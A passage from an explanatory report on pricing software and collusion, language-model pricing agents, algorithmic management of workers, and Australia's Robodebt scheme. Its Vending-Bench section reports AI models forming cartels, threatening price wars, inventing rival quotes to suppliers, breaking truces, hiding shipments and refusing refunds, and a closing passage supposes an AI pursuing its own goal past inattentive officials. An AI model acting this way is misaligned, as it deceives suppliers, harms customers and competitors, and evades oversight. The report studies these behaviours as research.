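The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a study of German gas stations by Stephanie Assad and co-authors, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. Pricing software became widely available to these stations around 2017. The stations did not disclose whether they used it, so the researchers inferred which ones did from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices.

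The study compared stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it. Stations with no competitor nearby did not raise their margins after adopting the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it.

This pattern points to weaker competition. If the software only predicted demand better, stations with no competitors and stations whose rivals still set prices by hand should have gained too. But the researchers couldn't see the programs, so they couldn't tell whether the software had learned to retaliate or followed rules someone wrote.

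### RealPage and the landlords' data

Software can also help competitors keep prices high by sharing information between them. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment owners and managers. The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage and a number of landlords. They alleged that RealPage collected nonpublic information from landlords and used it to align their rents, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

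A landlord can look up the rents neighboring buildings advertise, but not the rents their tenants agreed to pay. A landlord with several empty apartments might lower the rent for fear that the neighbors are already doing so. A recommendation based on the neighbors' leases can remove that fear. The Justice Department also objected to features that limited rent decreases and to meetings at which competing managers shared sensitive information, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

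RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on November 24, 2025. The company admitted no wrongdoing. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* and other summaries describe these main terms:

- The software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on certain data only if the data is at least a year old.
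- The software may not accept its own recommendations automatically unless the user turns this feature on.
- RealPage must stop surveying landlords to collect confidential data, a term reported by ProPublica.
- A court-approved monitor will check compliance, and RealPage must help the government in its case against property managers, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May. By July, judges had also approved the Justice Department's settlements with two large landlords, Greystar and LivCor. LivCor, which belongs to the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states another $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

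Renters began filing their own lawsuits in late 2022. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth almost $360 million. About forty landlords and managers will pay. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among them. The landlords and managers deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. Renters can file claims until January 29, 2027.

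Lawyers disagree about how much will change. Reed Smith sees limits on both the data and the design of pricing software, while Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* tells landlords to expect little change. The data rule would not restrict the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, which used only prices that every seller could see. The rule on automatic acceptance keeps a person involved in the decision, but it will change little if managers approve every recommendation.

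### Language models that set prices

Because of its general training, a language model can set prices from a manager's plain-language instructions, without months of practice in a particular market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested such agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), using a simulated market similar to Calvano and colleagues'. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude.

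This largely answers the objection about learning time. The researchers also found that small, innocent-looking changes to the instructions changed prices considerably. Their analysis suggests that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. A manager who tells an agent to think of long-term profit might therefore encourage collusion without realizing it.

Firms can also avoid competing with each other by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market among themselves.

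### Rival vending machines that can email each other

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, gives them more freedom than these experiments do. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. Some suppliers are dishonest. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

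If the models agree on a price by email, their collusion is explicit rather than tacit. They have formed an ordinary cartel, which would be illegal in a real market.

The table summarizes how the models behaved in Andon Labs' tests between May and September 2026. Claude models come from Anthropic, GPT models from OpenAI, Kimi from Moonshot AI and Grok from xAI.

| Model | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
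|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proposed every cartel in five arena games | Invented a rival quote |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted | Quoted real prices to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games | Invented quotes, broke 11 truces, paid $8.54 in refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it | Broke 2 truces, paid $655 in refunds |
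| Kimi K3 | Accepted Sol's minimum price | Broke 1 truce |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected it about thirty times | Invented quotes, refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Invented quotes, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |

Some of the cartels relied on the same threat as the two cable sellers. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 agreed to coordinate and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened other agents with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price.

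Fable 5 went further and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to collude, but two equally collusive models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

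Other agreements did not last. In a July game, the models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15. As soon as they agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch). Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian account of the game, adds that Opus 5 sold no water the next day and sent Sol an angry email. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked the simulation's "management" to fine or disqualify it.

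Management never intervened. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that management answered every complaint with the same automatic message. Opus 5 also recognized at one point that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

### Invented quotes and models that behaved better

Models sometimes misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives several examples. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing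 supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price.

The model steered the supplier through information alone, and the supplier had no way to check it.

Opus 5.5 shows that a developer can change one kind of misconduct without changing another. It took no part in cartels, unlike Opus 5 two months earlier, but it still lied to suppliers. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cartel and GPT-6 Sol did not, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

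Dishonesty was not necessary for a high score. When models ran a machine alone, GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs never found lying, earned the most, with an average of $15,515. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. Giving up cartels doesn't explain the difference between the two Claude models, because neither had competitors to collude with in these runs. Opus 5's average is also uncertain by about $2,100, which is more than the difference.

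### How much does a simulation tell us?

The models had a strong incentive to misbehave because they were told to do whatever it took to make money and nobody enforced any rules. A real firm might give its agent more careful instructions. TechRepublic cites a separate test of AI managers in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behavior in every model. But firms also set profit targets without saying how they may be met, and a manager in a hurry may not think to forbid cartels.

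Many of the models also recognized that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because the customers weren't real. A person who bluffs in a board game may be honest at work, so the models' conduct here may be a poor guide to how they would treat real customers. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder doubts the comparison, because it is less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. Andon Labs also has AI agents running real shops, where this problem doesn't arise.

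The lack of enforcement means these results could overstate or understate collusion in other markets. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it usually seemed to do so because of the possible consequences, so a model like it would probably collude less in a market with active regulators and more wherever it thought nobody would notice. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused because it considered collusion wrong. Fable 5 would fix prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided what was easiest to detect rather than what did the most harm, but warns against reading too much into one test.

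The results are therefore good evidence that some recent models will form cartels when profit is the only goal and nothing stops them, but they don't show how common this would be in real markets. Each comparison uses only a handful of games, and a new model can behave quite differently from the one it replaces. The arena also makes collusion unusually tempting and easy, because a few sellers share one location and most customers choose the cheapest.

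### The firm's goal and the software's methods

In all of these cases, the goal was profit, and it was institution-held because it came from the firm or from researchers standing in for one. Even Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies was a way to earn more for its vending machine, so it is not evidence of an AI-held goal.

If the allegations against RealPage are true, people designed the software to use competitors' data and organized the meetings, whereas in the experiments the software found its own way to keep prices high. A firm using such software might have asked it only for profit, as might a firm whose trading system learned to spoof.

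Unlike cartels such as those in the arena, Q-learning programs never communicate, so they leave no emails for investigators to read. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead obtain the programs and test them in a close copy of the market. Regulators could, for example, make one program cut its price and see whether the others retaliated, a kind of test they have never been able to run on human managers.

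## Software that manages workers

Uber's software sets what the passenger pays and what the driver is paid for each trip. It also decides which driver to offer the trip to, as a human dispatcher once would have. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to do some or all of a manager's work. The software may use AI or only follow fixed rules.

Software that manages workers has five main functions, and a food courier can encounter all of them in one evening. The app assigns a delivery, tracks the courier's location, evaluates the courier using speed and customer ratings, and calculates the fee. It can also close the courier's account if the ratings fall too low, which amounts to dismissal. Most workplaces automate only some of these functions and leave the rest to people.

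### How common is it?

The best international figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the OECD's survey of mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. The survey covered their firms' use of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The OECD's summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives the share of managers whose firms used these tools.

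| | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The numbers are high partly because the definition is broad. Software that only records working hours counts, and many of the tools don't use AI. But more than three-quarters of US managers also reported that their firms use at least ten of the 15 tools. Across all six countries, firms were more likely to use software to reward good work (23%) than to punish poor work (14%). The survey had no direct questions about software that sets pay or dismisses people, so it can't show how common such software is.

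Among managers who use the tools, 60% thought their decisions had improved, mainly because they had more information and could decide faster. Nearly two-thirds also had at least one concern. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), followed by being unable to follow the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). Almost 90% said their firms had some safeguard, such as guidelines or a complaints channel, but the OECD wants more research on whether these work.

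Workers give a less favorable account. *Computer in command* (2024), from the European center-left think tank FEPS, surveyed over 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced some form of algorithmic management, and they reported less autonomy, more work and more stress. Union members may be more critical than other workers, and these jobs might be stressful even without the software. The OECD is repeating its surveys of workers and employers in 2026.

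### Warnings and dismissals in the warehouse

Warehouse work is easy to measure because workers scan nearly every item they handle. Software can count the scans per hour, time the gaps between them, compare both with a target, and issue a warning to anyone who falls short. After enough warnings, it can produce a dismissal notice.

In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in a little over a year. The company replied that supervisors could override the system and that it coached workers before dismissing them. In 2021 it began averaging "time off task", its measure of long gaps between scans, over a longer period so that one bad shift would count for less.

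The letter is old and covers a single building. It also leaves out how often supervisors overrode the system, which would be the best evidence of whether they or the software made the decisions.

The number of scans is a proxy for good work. A twenty-minute gap between scans looks the same whether the worker was resting, helping a colleague or waiting for someone to fix a conveyor belt. Targets can also rise without anyone deciding to raise them. Suppose a warehouse uses its workers' average speed as the target, and five workers scan 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 items an hour. The target is 100. If the warehouse replaces the slowest worker with someone who scans 100, the target rises to 104, and the worker who has always scanned 100 now falls short.

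### What Uber pays its drivers

Uber drivers in the UK used to get a fixed share of each fare. Uber kept 20%, and later 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce "dynamic" pricing, in which software sets the fare and the driver's fee separately for each trip. Both depend on the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

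In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used the records of 258 UK drivers, who made more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, to work out what had changed. The drivers had used their data protection rights to get these records from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers.

A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that time spent waiting for a trip is working time, but Uber pays drivers only from when they set off to collect a passenger until the trip ends. The table shows average pay before costs such as fuel, adjusted for inflation.

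| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Only the time Uber pays for | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Drivers' pay fell by 14% per hour worked but only 3% per hour that Uber paid for, so most of the drop came from longer waits. Dividing the first measure by the second suggests that the share of drivers' working time that Uber paid for fell from about 60% to about 53%. Uber has little reason to shorten the waits, because they cost the company nothing and passengers get a car sooner when more drivers are free.

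Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

Uber's average cut per trip stayed at 25%, but its median cut rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. It also took a larger percentage of higher fares. If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 passengers paid, or 34%. This helps explain how Uber's revenue after paying the driver could rise by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip, while its average cut stayed the same. Part of the rise may have other causes, because the earlier figure covers the pandemic and prices in general rose in between.

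Drivers also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips to predict pay in another. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips then scored 0.89 on 2024, which suggests that drivers could eventually learn the new pattern. But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023, which suggests that dynamic pricing did not make all earlier experience useless. The −54 may partly reflect a flaw in the model trained on 2022 trips.

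In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that it did "not recognise the figures", that its average weekly share had been stable for several years, and that drivers see what they could earn from a trip before accepting it. The study may not represent Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, because those who sought help from Worker Info Exchange may have had more problems than most. Binns and colleagues also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of other changes, such as the arrival of more drivers. The evidence that Uber's cut now varies from trip to trip is much stronger, because that follows from how the new system works.

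*FairFare* (2025) collected similar data on 76,625 rides by 45 drivers in the United States. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 (about 55%) plus $2.82 in tips. The company may not have kept all of the rest.

The Dutch foundation WIE International is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, it alleges that Uber's software unlawfully sets pay and assigns trips without human involvement. Its economists estimate that two-thirds of the UK drivers in their data lost income, on average £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers lost an average of €7,508. These are the claimant's preliminary estimates.

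### What the Amsterdam court counted as a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A firm can try to avoid this restriction by adding a person at the end of the process. Uber's defense in a Dutch case depended on whether two such people had made a real decision.

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. The company said that software had flagged the drivers and that two employees on its risk team had then reviewed each case. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a lower court accepted this review as human intervention in the first ruling because the two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

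On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, says that Uber's internal rules required the reviewers to look beyond the software's information, but Uber did not show how the reviewers had influenced the outcome. Nothing indicated that Uber had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, adds that the reviewers worked remotely in Krakow and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The court thought their review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

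The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. The driver still lost the account, so the court required only a fair chance to change the decision. BDK Advokati concludes that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant facts.

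The court also ruled on information requests from drivers for Uber and its ride-hailing rival Ola. WageIndicator's *April 2023* lists what the Ola drivers asked about, including a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated trips. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the court counted several of the companies' processes as automated decisions, such as assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers, so drivers were entitled to learn the logic behind them. Uber had argued that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court did not accept that as a reason to refuse all explanation.

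The drivers won their case but did not immediately get an explanation. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The ruling covered temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these suspensions and deactivations.

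Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber plans to appeal the fine. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says the suspensions were usually brief. It also argues that few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

### Does a reviewer change the outcome?

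A reviewer is most useful when they have evidence the software lacks. Suppose a platform has 100,000 drivers, of whom 1,000 cheat, and its software flags 90% of the cheats and 1% of the honest drivers. It then flags 900 cheats and 990 honest drivers, so more than half of those flagged have done nothing wrong. A reviewer who sees only the software's evidence can't tell them apart and may well confirm all 1,890. A second reviewer with the same evidence will probably agree, so Uber's rule that two people had to agree was a weak safeguard. If the platform instead interviews every flagged driver, and the interviews clear four-fifths of the honest ones, 792 honest drivers keep their accounts.

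Reviewers may also follow the software even when they have better information. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch the gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to problems. When the aid failed to flag a problem, these students missed it about 41% of the time, while students without the aid missed about 3%. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though accurate gauges contradicted them.

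People do not always defer, though. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the human was less accurate. Neither experiment involved a reviewer deciding whether a stranger kept their job.

At work, the reviewer's position probably matters at least as much. Agreeing with the software takes a few seconds, while overriding it takes time and an explanation, and the reviewer may be blamed if the driver turns out to have cheated. A manager who can't follow the software's logic, a problem 27% reported in the OECD survey, also has little basis for objecting. People can ignore software as well as obey it, as Citigroup's trader did by clicking past hundreds of warnings. In both situations, the easiest action is to click "OK". Firms could show whether their reviewers make a difference by publishing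 how often they overturn a decision and how often they turn out to be right.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

In 2024 the European Union adopted a law that deals with several of these problems for people who find work through digital platforms. It also makes it easier for them to claim employee status. The EU has about 43 million such workers, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

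The Platform Work Directive bars platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data while the person isn't working or offering to work. Platforms must also tell workers which automated systems they use and the main factors in those systems' decisions.

Under the directive, only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker is entitled to a written reason and can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This goes further than the Amsterdam ruling, which considered what reviewers had done in particular cases but not what might happen to them if they disagreed with the software.

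An EU directive takes full effect in a country only once that country writes it into national law. The deadline was December 2, 2026, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that 23 countries missed it. The four that met it appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania, which are listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report. Just before the deadline, about half of the countries without a law were still debating one. Unions fear that some governments will use the new legislation to weaken workers' existing protections.

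Germany's upper house was still asking the government for a draft in the weeks before the deadline. It also wants food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports this because many couriers work for subcontractors, which may be their legal employers without controlling the app they take instructions from.

The directive also does not cover most ordinary workplaces, including warehouses that hire their own staff. The GDPR still applies there, and the European Commission's president has called for a wider initiative on algorithmic management.

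### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

The United States has no comparable national law, and the OECD describes its rules as a patchwork of state and local laws and enforcement by different agencies. California has gone furthest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a "No Robo Bosses" bill in October 2025 but signed a revised version, SB 947, in September 2026. The bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), announced the signing on September 30.

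California's No Robo Bosses Act bans employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Bot Mutiny's *California bans AI-only firing decisions with No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that if an employer relies "primarily" on software, a person must support the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the worker's personnel file. The worker must also get written notice that the employer mainly used AI, a description of the data, and the name of someone who can explain the decision.

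The requirement for other information is the most useful part, because it addresses the problem of reviewers who see only the data the software used. But an employer can avoid the extra steps by claiming that the software was only one of several factors. A personnel file may also consist largely of scores from the same software, in which case checking it would add nothing.

Newsom signed several related laws at the same time. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) lists a ban on using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotions and a rule that licensed health workers, not AI, must make clinical decisions. Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at the University of California, Berkeley, told Merchant that until now employers had "literally no rules of the road".

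### What the software does well

Software applies the same rule to everyone, which can protect workers from a supervisor who dislikes them, has favorites, forgets things or gets tired. The OECD sees more consistent and objective decisions as a possible benefit to workers as well as firms. Managers in the survey disagreed about whether the tools reduce bias. Those in the United States commonly thought they did, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. These are all opinions, and a rule can be unfair even when it is applied to everyone in the same way.

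Software also leaves records. Binns and colleagues could compare more than a million pay decisions because Uber had stored them. A dispatcher in the 1990s who gave the best trips to friends would have left much less evidence.

Better scheduling is another plausible benefit, but it depends on what the firm asks the software to do. In a workshop for the Oxford study, one driver suggested that Uber could advise drivers which hours to work so that they spend less time waiting. Uber has the data to try this, but the advice would help drivers most when too many of them are on the road, which is also when passengers get a car fastest.

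Milanez takes a similar view in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, which used a simulated system with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The system's settings could favor either productivity or job quality, and the study aimed to find out how consulting workers could improve both. About two-thirds of the managers in the OECD survey said their firms consult workers or their representatives about these tools.

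### Instructions that people cannot question

The goals in these cases were institution-held. Amazon wanted more items per hour, and Uber wanted revenue, enough available drivers and less fraud.

Software with authority over people's work and pay can influence them without giving orders. Uber drivers are free to refuse a trip, but some suspect they will get fewer offers if they do, and one described accepting unsuitable trips for this reason. The drivers don't know whether the software works this way, and Uber benefits from their caution even if it doesn't. In the Oxford data, drivers whose pay held up did accept slightly more of the trips they were offered, but that could have other explanations.

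Managers may not understand the software's reasoning either, so they may pass on a warning or a dismissal that they can't justify. The worker can't get a useful answer from the manager, and the manager may not know whom to ask. This works well enough for a firm when the software does what the firm wants. But if the software had a fault, or an AI agent recommended a dismissal for reasons of its own, the people carrying out the instruction would see nothing unusual.

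Workers might eventually notice a pattern, but this can be hard, as it was for Uber's drivers. The drivers suspected that the company was taking more than 25% of some fares, and a few had confirmed it by asking passengers. To find out how the cut varied across trips, they needed a legal right to their data, a nonprofit to collect it and researchers who worked with them for two years.

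## Government offices: automated decisions and AI advice

Welfare claimants can find it as hard as Uber drivers to learn how software reached a decision about them, and they can't take their claim elsewhere. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian agency used an automated calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without a legal basis, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The calculation was a simple fixed rule, not AI in the modern sense, but Robodebt is an unusually well-documented case of a government office pursuing a wrong objective through software while people held every job. AI can also affect a government by advising the people who run it, and the evidence for this comes mainly from experiments.

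### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian welfare recipients report what they earn each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight shrinks as their earnings rise. Tax records show what each employer paid a person over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt's software compared the two records. If they differed and the recipient didn't explain why, it spread the employer's figure evenly over all the fortnights in the period. Wherever this average was higher than the recipient could earn on full benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.

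The method is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight from July to December and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the financial year she earns and reports no income, and claims Newstart, the main unemployment benefit at the time. According to YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017), a single person received $538.80 a fortnight and could earn $104 before losing any of it. The benefit then fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

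| Per fortnight, January to June | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $522.60 |
| Benefit due | $538.80 | $16.20 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $522.60 |

The software divides her $26,000 by 26 fortnights to get $1,000 a fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights on Newstart, her false debt comes to $6,793.80. The agency could add a 10% penalty, for a total of about $7,473. She would then owe more than the $7,004.40 she received in benefits.

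Something like this happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a student benefit. Her 2019 court case led the government to admit that the method was unlawful. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford reports that among recipients with earnings, only about 5% of those on Newstart and less than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The agency could have checked this in the government's own data before it started.

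### Recipients had to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two records only prompted an investigation. Staff at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted each recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. From September 2016, the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week.

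These figures come from the royal commission, a public inquiry that examined the scheme and reported in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the scheme moved the burden of proof from the department to the recipient. People had to produce evidence of earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months and some of their employers had closed. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

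Many people never responded, because the letters went to old addresses or because they thought their dealings with the department were over. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% made contact. The software averaged the income of anyone who didn't respond, so the department could have predicted that most people would get a debt by default. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had processed.

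In the Federal Court's latest totals, Beach (2026) found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

### The legal warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Their reason was that the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging, and it said that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would not change.

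By early 2017 newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme. The Department of Social Services obtained a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who said averaging was acceptable as a last resort but cited no law or court ruling. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman did not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was sound.

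In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department never asked for a final version. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, also concluded that averaging was not permissible without other evidence, and the government gave up the method that November.

### Why officials did not stop it

The royal commission found that officials were eager to please ministers who wanted savings. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when Cabinet approved the plan and later prime minister, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The commission, as quoted by Beach, describes pressure spreading down through management. It also found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be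 misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared.

Outside checks also failed. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department obeyed each ruling only in the individual case and kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easy because the tribunal did not publish these decisions, so one recipient's successful appeal did not help others.

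The commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents, so its account of who received which warning is strong evidence. Officials' intentions are harder to establish. The commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the other department while it prepared the Cabinet proposal, and one had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption body did not refer anyone for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court. If these findings are right, the scheme could keep running with few corrupt officials, mainly because other people did not ask questions or did not insist on answers.

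### The settlement

The government refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. It also paid about $112 million under a first class action settlement in 2021. Documents that emerged at the royal commission then supported the more serious claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. On June 23, 2026, Beach approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million on top of the first. It consists of $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration.

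About 125,000 people have registered for the robodebt settlement, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. A litigation funder receives $35 million of the compensation, which leaves at most about $3,500 per person on average. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their category, or have their losses assessed individually. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

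### What a simple rule has to do with AI

In Robodebt, the government held the goal, which was to save money. The software, which could not learn, plan or want anything, produced debts that were a poor proxy for what people owed.

The case is still relevant to AI because people often expect human officials to stop a harmful system. The departments had lawyers, managers, ministers and complaints staff, some of whom understood the problem, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. Better advice would not have been enough, because officials received the best advice first and worked around it. An AI system pursuing its own goal could have benefited from the same habits, as long as its goal also produced savings on paper.

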